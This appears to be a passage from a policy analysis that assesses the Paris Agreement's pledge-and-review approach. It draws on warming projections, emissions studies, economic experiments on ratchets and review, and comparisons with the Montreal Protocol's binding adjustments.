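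The United States made its targets much stricter between its two exits from the Paris Agreement. Biden's government promised to cut emissions by 50–52 per cent by 2030 and then, in December 2024, by 61–66 per cent by 2035. By then Trump had won the election, and there was little prospect that the next government would pursue the new target. Both targets were well below projected emissions, and the country was already likely to miss the 2030 one under Biden's policies.

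The exit removed the US targets, and the government also ended many of its climate policies through separate domestic decisions. In July 2025 Trump signed a law that ended most of the clean energy tax credits Congress had passed in 2022, and his administration began to repeal limits on emissions from vehicles and power plants. Dafnomilis and colleagues estimate that these rollbacks add about 1 billion tonnes to annual US emissions in 2030 and 1.5 billion in 2035, which is more than three times the UK's emissions in 2019. Trump could have made the same changes without leaving the agreement, since missing a target does not in itself breach it.

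The loss of the US targets raises projected warming only slightly. Climate Action Tracker estimates the increase at 0.06–0.07°C by 2100 if the US net-zero goal is also excluded. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), a summary of UNEP's findings, gives a rounded figure of 0.1°C.

The US exit looks more serious when compared with what the latest pledges added to existing policies. According to the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, UNEP found in 2025 that the G20's 2035 pledges, including the US pledge, would bring emissions only 2.8 billion tonnes below the level expected under current policies. In projections by Dafnomilis and colleagues, the US target was 2.2 to 2.8 billion tonnes below the level expected under existing US policies. The two estimates come from different models, so subtracting one from the other would be unreliable, but they suggest that much of the extra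 effort in the G20's pledges came from the United States, which was about to leave.

There is little sign that other governments openly weakened their targets in response to the US withdrawals. No other country has left the Paris Agreement. China and Japan announced net-zero dates in the autumn of 2020, weeks before the first US exit. Brazil and Mexico loosened their 2030 targets that December, but Biden had already won the election and promised to rejoin, so the US exit is not an obvious cause. After the second withdrawal order, the EU, China and India all announced 2035 targets that were stricter on paper than their 2030 ones.

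Argentina came closest to following the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Its delegation walked out of the Baku climate conference in November 2024, and President Javier Milei's government considered leaving the agreement, but Argentina was still a party a year later.

The effect on policy is harder to judge. Climate Action Tracker groups Canada and New Zealand with the United States as countries rolling back climate action. Canada scrapped its consumer carbon price in 2025 and paused its electric-vehicle sales requirement for 2026 models, but both measures were already under political pressure at home.

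The American retreat has also reduced the money available to other countries. The United States withdrew in early 2025 from a partnership that helps South Africa replace coal power, although other partners' pledges still came to $12.8 billion. For developing countries with conditional targets, losing such funding could weaken a commitment even if the text of the NDC stays the same.

Governments might also have pledged more for 2035 if the United States had stayed in the Paris Agreement. China's and India's targets already allowed more emissions than the two countries were expected to produce before the second US withdrawal, so the withdrawal cannot explain why those targets were weak, though it may have reduced the pressure to strengthen them.

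## How much of the fall in projected warming the pledges explain

Defenders of the Paris Agreement often point out that projected warming has fallen by about 1°C since 2015. Climate Action Tracker's projection for 2100 under existing policies fell from 3.6°C in 2015 to about 2.6°C in 2025. Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute, one of the groups behind the Tracker, made this case at the Belém conference. The Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook now for four years* quotes him as saying that the agreement had sparked investment and reforms "that would simply not have happened without it". Carbon Brief reports that UNEP also calls the agreement "pivotal" in lowering the projections.

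The fall is real, but part of it comes from changes in method and from trends that began before 2015.

### How a warming projection is made

UNEP first projects emissions up to 2035 under three scenarios. In one, governments carry out only the policies they have already adopted. In another, they also meet their unconditional NDCs, and in the third, they meet their conditional ones too. UNEP then extends each scenario to 2100, usually by assuming that governments continue with similar effort. In the most optimistic version, governments also keep their net-zero promises. UNEP converts the emissions into temperatures with a simple climate model called FaIR.

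UNEP's headline figure is the level that warming has a 66 per cent chance of staying below, so it is higher than a central estimate. The uncertainty is large. Climate Action Tracker gives a range of 2.2 to 3.4°C around its current-policies figure of 2.7°C.

Few policies or targets cover the years after 2035, so projected warming for 2100 depends heavily on how analysts extend each scenario. In 2025 the Tracker lowered its current-policies projection by 0.1°C, largely because it had changed how it extended China's emissions to 2100. A year later it raised the projection by 0.1°C, mostly because of new historical data and refined projections.

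### The projections since 2015

| Projected warming by 2100 (°C) | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNEP, current policies | Just below 4 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| UNEP, NDCs fully met | 3–3.5 | 2.6–2.8 | 2.3–2.5 | 2.6 |
| UNEP, net-zero promises included | – | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Tracker, current policies | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Tracker, 2030 and 2035 targets met | – | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
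| Tracker, submitted or binding long-term targets included | – | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Tracker, all announced net-zero promises included | – | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The 3–3.5°C figure for 2015 comes from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), which does not specify a scenario. The figure is probably for a scenario in which governments met their first pledges, since UNEP's figure for the policies of the time is higher.

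If governments met all their current NDCs, warming would be only 0.1 to 0.2°C lower than under existing policies. In the Tracker's projections, long-term targets and net-zero promises would lower it by another 0.5 to 0.7°C. Most of the reduction that governments have promised but not yet backed with policies therefore depends on mid-century goals, which the five-yearly NDC cycle does not renew.

UNEP's projection with NDCs met improved by 0.3°C in 2025, but a third of this came from changes in method. New policies and pledges accounted for the other 0.2°C, and UNEP warned that the US exit from the Paris Agreement would soon cancel about 0.1°C of that:

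*0.3°C − 0.1°C (method) − 0.1°C (US exit) = 0.1°C*

In 2026 projected warming under the NDCs rose to 2.6°C. UNEP attributed the rise to the formal US withdrawal and to revised estimates of past emissions, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). The reported increase is about 0.1°C, so the new figure should probably be compared with the 2025 figure of 2.5°C for unconditional NDCs, not with the whole 2025 range. The projection with net-zero promises also rose, from 1.9 to 2.1°C, which Rogelj attributes mainly to the US rollbacks.

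Climate Action Tracker concludes that collective climate action has "essentially stalled for five consecutive years", with advances in some countries cancelling out retreats in others. Its projection of warming under current policies had already fallen to 2.7°C in 2021, when most governments completed their first update under the Paris Agreement. The projection was still 2.7°C in 2026, after the Glasgow request, the global stocktake and the 2035 pledges.

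This timing weakens the case for the ratchet more than the case for the agreement itself. Adopting the agreement and making the first pledges could have contributed to the early fall in projected warming. The later rounds of pledges came after that fall and so could not have contributed to it, though they may have prevented a rise.

### What earlier trends already implied

A projection based on current policies leaves out measures that governments have yet to adopt. If governments keep adopting measures at their usual pace, the projection will tend to fall even without a new treaty. A forecast based on past trends includes this usual rate of improvement, so it is useful to compare the outcome with that forecast.

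Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2025), in *Mitigation efforts to reduce carbon dioxide emissions and meet the Paris Agreement*, made this comparison. They split emissions into three factors:

*CO₂ emissions = population × GDP per person × carbon intensity*

They used data from 1960 to 2015 to forecast each factor by country, and then compared the forecasts with events up to 2024.

| Change from 2015 to 2024 | Median forecast from earlier trends | Implied by first NDCs | Outcome |
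|---|---|---|---|
| World CO₂ emissions | +5.3% | −7% | +5.6% |
| World carbon intensity | −20% | −31% | −25% |
| China's carbon intensity | −25% | −36% | −37% |
| US CO₂ emissions | +2% | −15% | −10% |
| Germany's CO₂ emissions | −2% | −9% | −28% |

World emissions rose almost exactly as much as earlier trends implied. Carbon intensity improved more than the median forecast, but the improvement was well within the forecast's 90 per cent range of 8 to 27 per cent. If carbon intensity had matched the median forecast, emissions in 2024 would have been about 7 per cent higher. That difference includes the effects of the Paris Agreement, cheaper technology and chance.

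The improvement looks larger compared with the long-run average. *The Paris Agreement is working but not well enough* (2025), a University of Washington press release on the study, reports that carbon intensity fell by 3.1 per cent a year after the agreement, compared with 1.1 per cent before. But the median forecast already implied a fall of about 2.4 per cent a year, so earlier trends account for roughly two-thirds of the acceleration.

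Slower economic growth cannot explain the fall in projected warming. World GDP grew by 41 per cent over the nine years, faster than expected, and this more than cancelled out the improvement in carbon intensity.

On this method, the central estimate of warming by 2100 fell from 2.6°C with data up to 2015 to 2.4°C with data up to 2024. The chance of staying below 2°C hardly changed, from 18 to 17 per cent, while the chance of exceeding 3°C fell from 26 to 9 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable with UNEP's, which use a 66 per cent chance and cover all greenhouse gases. But the central estimate fell by only 0.2°C, compared with about 1°C in the other two series, which suggests that much of the apparent progress was already likely in 2015.

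Adrian Raftery, who led the research, writes in *Did the Paris Climate Agreement Work?* that the data are consistent with an effect but that the researchers cannot be sure the agreement caused the improvement. The press release's title goes further and credits the agreement.

### Cheaper clean energy

In 2015 the International Energy Agency (IEA) found that the first Paris pledges would slow the growth of energy emissions but not bring a peak by 2030, according to PV Tech's *IEA report*. In 2024 the IEA expected existing policies alone to bring carbon dioxide emissions in 2030 to 4 per cent below the 2023 level, according to Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*. The outlook under existing policies was by then better than the 2015 outlook under the pledges.

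Falling costs are an obvious reason. According to PV Tech, the IEA found that average generation costs had fallen in a decade by 90 per cent for solar and by two-thirds for onshore wind. A chart in The Guardian's *Clean energy expansion is improving the outlook for CO2 emissions* (2023) shows how much solar, wind, electric vehicles and other causes each contributed to the improvement in projected 2030 energy emissions since before Paris.

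Forecasts can also change quickly without a new round of pledges. Between its 2023 and 2024 outlooks, the IEA raised its estimate of how much oil electric vehicles would displace in 2030 from 4 million to 6 million barrels a day. In 2026 the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a major oil shipping route, gave countries another reason to electrify. Evans (2026) reports that the IEA saw the resulting energy shock speeding up that shift.

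However, cheaper technology is partly a result of policy. Manufacturers learn to make solar panels and batteries more cheaply as they produce more of them, and for years much of the demand came from subsidies and government targets. In a survey for the OECD's *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*, policymakers and other climate experts attributed 61 to 67 per cent of the progress needed to limit warming to 1.5°C to market-based measures, regulation and support for green innovation, and only 11 to 12 per cent to technology without supporting policy. These are opinions about what will be needed, not measurements of what happened, but they show why cheap solar power alone does not refute the case for the agreement.

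Still, evidence that policy matters does not show that a pledge caused the policy. Governments supported solar power before 2015, and they have reasons to do so that have little to do with the climate, such as reducing fuel imports, building an industry and cleaning the air.

### Studies of the agreement's own effect

A direct test would compare countries that joined the Paris Agreement with similar countries that did not. But Paulin (2025) points out in *The Effect of the Paris Agreement on Carbon Emissions*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, that there are few true controls because nearly every country joined. Researchers also cannot assign countries to a treaty at random.

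De Silva and Tenreyro (2021), in *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes*, studied the Kyoto Protocol, the Copenhagen Accord and the Paris Agreement using carbon dioxide data up to 2018. They weighted countries by their estimated likelihood of signing, so that signatories and non-signatories had similar characteristics. Signatories of Kyoto and Copenhagen reduced their emissions significantly compared with non-signatories, and those with quantifiable targets reduced them further. Paris had no visible effect, though they warn that it may have been too early to detect one.

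The Copenhagen result is encouraging for pledge-and-review because governments chose those targets themselves. But weighting can correct only for differences researchers can measure. A government that already plans to close coal plants is more likely to make a pledge, and its emissions will fall whether or not the pledge has any effect.

Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, by contrast found no significant effect of Kyoto for any major emitter with a binding target. They used the synthetic control method, which compares a country with a weighted mix of others that had similar emissions before the treaty. They also warned that comparisons between countries can invalidate findings from more traditional statistical methods. Researchers therefore disagree about Kyoto's effect, even though it had clear non-participants and a longer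 data record.

*We'll Always Have Paris*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, finds no global effect of the Paris Agreement in data from 2006 to 2023. Of the 20 largest emitters, 14 decarbonised faster after the agreement and six decarbonised more slowly. The global rate hardly changed because the six produced slightly more of the world's carbon dioxide than the 14 (41.4 per cent compared with 39.2 per cent) and China's decarbonisation slowed a great deal.

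This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found that carbon intensity improved much faster after 2015, including in China. Different baselines probably explain much of the difference. Jiang and colleagues used trends since 1960, while AEI's data begin in 2006, when China's efficiency was already improving quickly. Neither comparison separates the agreement's effect from everything else that changed around 2015.

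The OECD asked respondents what would have happened without the agreement. About 70 per cent of government respondents and 52 per cent of other experts agreed that their country's climate policies were stringent in 2024, but only 32 to 41 per cent thought the policies would have been stringent without the agreement. Between 76 and 79 per cent thought the agreement had made national targets stronger, and 68 to 76 per cent thought it had lowered emissions. Respondents may know about cabinet decisions that do not appear in emissions data. But nobody can check their answers about what would have happened otherwise, and many of them work on climate policy and have reason to believe their work matters.

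### Whether the pledges led or followed

The strongest argument for the pledges is that they influenced expectations. Once nearly every government had promised to limit emissions, a company planning a power plant or a car factory had more reason to expect stricter rules and a larger market for clean products. Investment then lowered costs, which made later climate laws easier to pass. De Silva and Tenreyro cite Ramadorai and Zeni (2020), who found that the announcement of the Paris Agreement significantly affected North American companies' efforts to reduce emissions.

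National policy also provides some evidence. The UK's 2030 target, set before the Glasgow conference, went beyond what its domestic law required. US emissions fell by 10 per cent when earlier trends implied a slight rise, and Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that measures adopted in response to the agreement had an effect. Comparing signatories with non-signatories would not reveal an effect that spreads through markets, because cheaper solar panels help both.

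The opposing case is that governments mostly promised what they already expected to do. China and India set 2035 targets above their projected emissions, and the EU's Kyoto target followed a law it had already passed. Germany's emissions fell three times as far as its first NDC implied, so something other than that target must explain most of the reduction. De Silva and Tenreyro found that carbon taxes and emissions trading schemes reduced emissions materially, while other climate laws each had little effect. Europe's largest emissions trading scheme was already more than a decade old when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

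The pledges more plausibly lowered projected warming through the agreement's early influence on investment than through the repeated tightening of targets. The agreement probably made some policies and investments happen sooner, but the evidence does not support crediting it with most of the 1°C fall.

In Jiang and colleagues' projections, warming would reach 2.3°C if governments met their original NDCs and then returned to existing trends, compared with 2.2°C if they met the updated ones. If they continued to cut emissions at the same rate after 2030, the figures would be 2.1 and 2.0°C. The first update therefore lowered projected warming by about 0.1°C, provided that governments met the stricter targets. Germany's estimated chance of meeting its target fell from 97 per cent under the original NDC to 22 per cent under the updated one, and China's fell from 26 to 8 per cent.

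## Experiments and models of pledge-and-review

Economists can create in a laboratory the comparison group that the Paris Agreement lacks. They randomly assign people to groups, some of which play a game with a review or a ratchet while the others play it without one. The players are usually students and the stakes are a few euros, so the results are better evidence of how people react to a rule than of what governments will do.

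Most of these experiments use a public-goods game, in which each player can pay for something that benefits the whole group. In the version used by Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, each of four players receives 100 tokens and decides how many to put in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays half a token to each of the four:

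*Player's payoff = 100 − own contribution + 0.5 × the group's total contribution*

| Players who contribute all 100 tokens | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each player who keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 |
| One | 50 | 150 |
| Two | 100 | 200 |
| Three | 150 | 250 |
| Four | 200 | – |

A player earns 50 tokens more by keeping everything than by contributing everything, whatever the others do. Yet all four players earn twice as much if everyone contributes everything as they would if nobody contributed. Cutting emissions is similar, because a country pays the full cost of its cuts but receives only part of the benefit.

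Real players are less selfish than this calculation suggests. Many are conditional cooperators, who contribute as long as others do. They tend to stop contributing when they find free riders in their group. In the 2024 experiment, the average contribution fell from 46 tokens in the first round to 11 in the fifth.

### What a review changes

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether reviewing one another's pledges makes people contribute more. They divided 195 students in Magdeburg into 39 groups of five. Each player received 5 chips worth €0.10 and 15 chips worth €1, which stood for cheap and expensive ways to cut emissions. Every chip a player contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group.

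The game also included a catastrophe that cost each member €20 if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. Above 50 chips, the chance of this loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. A group had only 25 cheap chips, so it could not reduce the risk without using expensive ones. Each player would earn €24 if everyone contributed everything, and €14.50 if everyone acted selfishly.

Each group began by choosing a collective target, the median of its members' proposals. Players then announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions of the game, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). Depending on the version, they did this after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. Everyone saw the average grades, which had no effect on earnings.

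In every version, average targets were higher than pledges, and pledges were higher than contributions. Review led players to pledge more, and it raised group targets when it came straight after the pledges or at the end. It had a weaker effect on contributions. The largest increase in contributions, 19 per cent, came when the review was at the end, and this lowered the average chance of catastrophe from 84 to 62 per cent. Each version had only about ten groups, so a difference of that size could be due to chance, but the experiment cannot rule out a useful effect either.

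The grades suggest that reviewing contributions against pledges could backfire, because a government that expects such a review has a reason to pledge less. When players had only pledges to judge, they gave better grades to those who pledged more. By the end they could compare pledges with contributions, and players who had pledged more received worse grades for the same contribution.

High pledges also didn't guarantee high contributions. The 11 most successful groups had pledged 91 chips on average and the six least successful about 75, but some players who pledged a lot gave very little. Barrett and Dannenberg defined free riders as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. The successful groups had almost none. The unsuccessful groups had 1.7 on average, and other members responded by cutting their own contributions in the second stage.

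Governments face harder conditions than these students did. The game's chips are easy to count and compare, whereas NDCs come in several incompatible forms, and almost 200 parties have to cooperate instead of five. But the students were anonymous and played for money only once, while governments meet every year and may care more about their reputations. The game also had only one cycle of pledges, so it tested review but not a ratchet.

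### Starting low under a ratchet

If a player's contribution in one round sets the minimum for the next, the player has a reason to start low. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The idea goes back to Berliner's 1957 study of managers in the Soviet planned economy, where good results in one period could raise the target for the next.

Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, tested for a ratchet effect in a public-goods game with 340 students in groups of four. The students played five games of five periods each. Some groups chose their contributions freely in every period. In a second set of groups, a player's contribution could not fall from one period to the next, and in a third set it had to rise. The table shows how much players cooperated, on a scale from 0 (what a purely selfish player would contribute) to 100 (the best contribution for the group).

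| | No ratchet | Contributions may not fall | Contributions must rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 49 | 11 | 10 |
| Last period | 29 | 32 | 30 |
| Average of all periods | 40 | 22 | 20 |

Contributions rose under both ratchets and fell without one. But the ratchet groups started so low that they had only just caught up by the last period, and they contributed about 30 per cent less in total. Someone who saw only the ratchet groups might have concluded from their steady increases that the rule was working. Rising NDCs could be misread in the same way.

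Standard theory does not predict this loss, since a purely selfish player would contribute the same total with or without a ratchet. Gallier and Sturm attribute the loss to fear of exploitation. Without a ratchet, a player who gives a lot and sees others give little can cut back in the next period, but a ratchet prevents this. Some governments raised the same worry in the Paris negotiations when they opposed a ban on weaker targets.

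How players changed their behaviour from one game to the next supports this explanation. Under the ratchets, players who had given more than the rest of their group cooperated 7 to 9 points less in the next game than other players, controlling for how much each had given before. Without a ratchet, the difference was less than 1 point. The low starts appeared in the first game, so many players seem to have foreseen the danger before experiencing it.

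Later experiments also found that contributions start lower under a ratchet, but not always that they are lower overall. In the simpler token game, played by 368 students, Gallier and colleagues found that a ratchet cut the average first-round contribution from 46 to 21 tokens. Contributions then rose enough to make up most of the difference. The averages over all five rounds, 31.5 tokens without the ratchet and 28.7 with it, were statistically indistinguishable. Neither experiment found that a ratchet increased total contributions.

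Gallier and Sturm also cite older experiments, by Dorsey (1992) and Kurzban and colleagues (2001), in which a ratchet did help. Players could raise their pledges continuously while watching what others did, and only the pledge at the end of a period counted, so they could move up in small steps. Each new period started afresh. Governments that set a target every five years are closer to the players in the newer experiments.

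There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Gallier and Sturm describe a study by Amano and Ohashi (2018) of a Japanese rule that set the future efficiency standard for televisions at the level of the most efficient model on sale in a base year. Manufacturers held back the efficiency of their products so they could keep selling less efficient ones. These companies had a lot of money at stake, but they were avoiding a stricter standard and did not have to worry about free riders.

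Gallier and Sturm warn that their game is highly stylised. The players were identical, the experimenters imposed the ratchet, and nobody could break the rule or leave. The Paris ratchet is much looser, because a party can miss its target without penalty or withdraw. This looseness should make governments less afraid of making ambitious first pledges, but it also allows contributions to fall, which the rule prevented in the laboratory. China and India set targets above their expected emissions. This is consistent with strategic under-pledging but does not prove it, because governments also have other reasons for caution, such as uncertain economic growth.

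### Making it safer to start high

If players start low because they fear exploitation, a rule that reduces this risk should lead them to start higher. Alt, Gallier and colleagues tested one such rule in *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (2022). Before each game, every player proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal became the minimum for the whole group. The ratchet applied from the second period. Proposing a high minimum is safe under this rule because it takes effect only if everyone else proposes at least as much.

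When the minimum was binding, cooperation averaged 49 on the same scale, compared with 25 under the ratchet alone and 38 with no ratchet. A non-binding minimum produced an average of 34, which was not significantly higher than the ratchet alone. Cooperation under the non-binding minimum started at 49 in the first game, but some players gave less than the agreed minimum, and others then reduced their own contributions. By the last game, players on average gave less than the minimum their group had just agreed.

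Alt and colleagues reused 57 groups from the earlier experiment for the versions with no minimum, so part of this evidence is not new. They also concede that sovereign states could hardly introduce a binding minimum, and the version that governments could adopt most easily is the one that failed. One reluctant player can also keep a binding minimum low for everyone. Even with a binding minimum, groups achieved only about half the possible increase in contributions.

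Players contributed more when they could do so in smaller steps. Gallier and colleagues let some groups split each round into five decisions, so that players could give a little, see what the others gave and then add more. Average contributions rose from 31.5 to 59.5 tokens without a ratchet, and from 28.7 to 58.4 with one. This is probably because disappointment has a stronger effect than guilt, and small steps limit how much a player can be exploited before noticing it. In the version with one decision per round and no ratchet, players who had given more than their group cut their next contribution by 17 tokens on average, while those who had given less raised theirs by only 6.

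Gallier and colleagues take this as support for more frequent climate commitments, but the comparison is loose. Each small step in the game was an actual payment that everyone saw immediately and nobody could take back within the round. A government that submits an NDC every year is only making promises more often, and others must wait for emissions data to see whether it keeps them. When governments shortened the interval after Glasgow, few strengthened their targets.

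### Depth against participation

Governments, unlike players in a laboratory experiment, can refuse to take part, and an agreement that demands little may attract more of them. The economist Bård Harstad has modelled this trade-off. His *Pledge-and-review bargaining* (2023) describes a game in which each party proposes only its own contribution and all parties must then approve the whole set. A party can reject the set but cannot change anyone else's pledge. A rejection delays the agreement for everyone until the parties make new pledges.

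Each party can pledge less than the others want, because the others may prefer a slightly weak pledge to a delay. Uncertainty about how much delay the others will tolerate restrains each party, since the less it pledges, the more likely someone is to reject the whole set of pledges. Joint bargaining creates stronger pressure to cut emissions, because a party can offer deeper cuts on condition that others make them too. Each party's cut then reflects the benefits to the whole group.

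Harstad (2020), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, an earlier paper on the move from Kyoto to Paris, applies this difference to climate treaties. It comes down to a weight, *w*, that each country gives to the other members' interests when it sets its pledge. The weight is 1 under joint bargaining and smaller under pledge-and-review. The model then has a simple solution:

*Extra cut by each member = w × (number of members − 1) × k*

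*Number of countries that join = 1 + 2/w, rounded down*

The extra cut is the amount a country reduces emissions beyond what its own self-interest would justify, and *k* depends on the benefits and costs of cutting. The table compares the two methods for 21 countries, with *k* set to 1 and an illustrative weight of 0.1 for pledge-and-review.

| | Joint bargaining (*w* = 1) | Pledge-and-review (*w* = 0.1) |
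|---|---|---|
| Extra cut by each country if all 21 must join | 20 | 2 |
| Total if all 21 must join | 420 | 42 |
| Countries that join if they can stay out | 3 | 21 |
| Extra cut by each member in that case | 2 | 2 |
| Total in that case | 6 | 42 |

Pledge-and-review delivers a tenth as much when membership is compulsory but seven times as much when it is voluntary, because many more countries then join. A country gains from joining because the other members cut more on its behalf, but it must also cut more itself. The cost of its own cuts rises with their square, so a country is soon better off staying out if members must make deep cuts.

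Joint bargaining can still be better if enough countries will take part under either method. In Harstad's example with 195 potential members, the countries certain to join prefer a deep agreement among themselves if there are at least 29 of them. Otherwise they prefer pledge-and-review, because it brings in the rest. Kyoto's first period had 37 countries with targets, and several of them refused targets for the second, so the model fits the switch to pledge-and-review under Paris.

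The fit is weaker evidence than it looks because Harstad chose the weight for pledge-and-review to produce near-universal participation, so the participation figure is an input rather than a prediction. The basic model also assumes that every country has the same costs and benefits as the others.

The model's approval stage departs further from reality. Governments submitted their first pledges before they adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015, so they could in principle have refused to conclude it if the pledges were too weak. Nobody has to approve the NDCs that have followed, so the threat of rejection that supports pledges in the model hardly exists in the later rounds, when pledges are supposed to tighten.

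This stage may matter a good deal. In a laboratory test of a simplified version of the game, pledge-and-review increased efficiency in every setting tested, even where the theory predicted no gain. The researchers think it helped conditional cooperators learn without risk how cooperative their partners were. Players in this experiment could reject a weak set of pledges before anyone paid, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players could only grade a weak pledge.

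Harstad also considers how long each round of pledges should last. Long rounds prevent countries from agreeing to deeper cuts after clean technology improves, but short rounds discourage them from investing in that technology, because a country with plenty of clean energy expects to have to cut more in the next round. In the model, investment just before a new round falls to the level it would have without any agreement. The token game did not include investment, so it could not show this drawback of frequent renegotiation.

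Theorists have more recently looked for ways countries can safely offer deep cuts. *Solving dilemma games with evolving conditional commitments* (2026) proves that binding conditional promises can sustain an efficient outcome in a broad class of dilemmas, without a central authority to enforce a joint agreement. The EU's and Australia's conditional offers at Copenhagen were not binding in this sense.

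### How much pressure criticism creates

Pledge-and-review has no sanctions, so it relies partly on governments' fear of public criticism. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested whether foreign criticism changes what American voters think of their government. For their main experiment, in 2018, they had 2,884 adults read about a future in which the United States had promised to cut emissions by 25 per cent. In different versions, the government then cut them by 25 per cent, by 5 per cent or not at all. Half the respondents also read that many countries had said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

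Criticism from other countries lowered approval most when the government had kept only part of its promise. Approval of a 5 per cent cut, when it had promised 25 per cent, fell from 64 to 42 per cent. Criticism hardly changed approval when the government had done nothing, which only 17 per cent approved of, or when it had kept its promise in full. Without criticism, making the full cut instead of the 5 per cent cut raised approval by only 9 points. If other countries criticised the government only when it fell short, the full cut raised approval by about 30 points.

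But a government can limit the damage by apologising and promising to do more, which shrank the loss of approval for the 5 per cent cut from 22 to 8 points. Telling other countries not to meddle had little effect. Criticism from allies worked no better than criticism from other countries, and it moved Democrats more than Republicans.

These results are about whether a government keeps a pledge, not whether it makes a stricter one. Every respondent read about the same 25 per cent promise, so the experiment does not show how voters would react to a government that promised 5 per cent and delivered it. If critics focus on broken promises, such a government might escape most of the blame. Similarly, Barrett and Dannenberg's students gave better final grades to players with modest pledges.

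The effect on a real government would probably be smaller. Tingley and Tomz told respondents about the criticism, but many voters would never hear of it. They also asked about only a single policy, and they note that criticism might have had less effect on approval of particular politicians, which depends on many things besides climate policy.

People who work on climate policy are fairly optimistic about public criticism. UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* reports a survey of more than 800 diplomatic and scientific experts who had registered for UN climate conferences. Some 77 per cent supported using the Paris transparency system to compare countries' efforts, and 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect. The respondents know the negotiations much better than students or ordinary voters do, but they were judging a process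 they take part in, and they do not decide what their governments will accept.

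## Tightening by vote or by formula in the Montreal Protocol and the EU carbon market

Under pledge-and-review, only the state that has to carry out a target can make it stricter. Two other systems don't leave that decision to each state, an option that designers of any compute cap would also have to consider. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, a meeting of the parties can lower a limit for all of them. In the EU carbon market, which opened in 2005, the limit falls every year by an amount fixed in law.

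### How the Montreal parties change a limit

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol* sets out the adjustment procedure. Experts assess the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years, and the parties may change a limit on the basis of these assessments. The secretariat must send any proposed change to all governments at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. At the meeting the parties must try to reach consensus, and they may vote only "as a last resort".

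An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the United Nations notifies governments, and no parliament has to ratify it. A government can avoid the new limit only by leaving the protocol, which requires a year's notice.

Under the 1987 rules, a vote passed only if two-thirds of the parties present and voting agreed, and those parties had to account for at least half of total consumption of the controlled chemicals. This let the largest users, mainly the United States and western Europe, block a change. The London Amendment of 1990, published by UNEP, replaced the consumption test with a double majority. Two-thirds of the parties voting must still agree, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

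If 110 developing and 40 developed countries voted, for example, an adjustment would need 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. Twenty developed countries or 55 developing countries could therefore block it.

The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus and have never held such a vote. The rule probably still affects the talks, since a government that holds out alone knows the others can go ahead without it. At the Antalya climate conference, by contrast, Russia and the Arab Group could prevent a decision that most other governments wanted.

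### From halving CFCs to ending them

The main targets in 1987 were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The original text, in EUR-Lex's *Montreal Protocol*, limited each party's consumption and production to 50 per cent of the 1986 level from mid-1998. This cut would take effect unless a two-thirds majority of the parties voted to stop it. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay each step by ten years.

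Scientists soon established that CFCs were causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and also found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. The parties responded with two adjustments, in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992. The table shows how these adjustments changed the CFC limit for developed countries.

| Year | Limit set in 1987 (% of 1986 level) | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
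|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Within five years, a promise to halve CFCs by the late 1990s became a ban from 1996, except for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries followed the London schedule with a ten-year delay and stopped in 2010.

The London meeting also allows a direct comparison of adjustments with an ordinary amendment, because the parties adopted both on 29 June 1990. The adjustments, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), entered into force on 7 March 1991, after eight months. The amendment, which added chemicals that the protocol did not yet cover, needed 20 ratifications and entered into force in August 1992, after 25 months. If the CFC limits had needed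 ratification too, the CFC ban due to start in 2000 would have become law only three months before the parties met in Copenhagen to bring it forward.

UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, five of them in the first decade. Some adjustments were very small. One tightened the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to the ozone layer. A country's limit was its HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 3.1% of its CFC consumption that year. In 1995 the parties lowered the percentage to 2.8%, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The 2007 adjustment was much larger and brought the end of most HCFC use in developing countries forward from 2040 to 2030.

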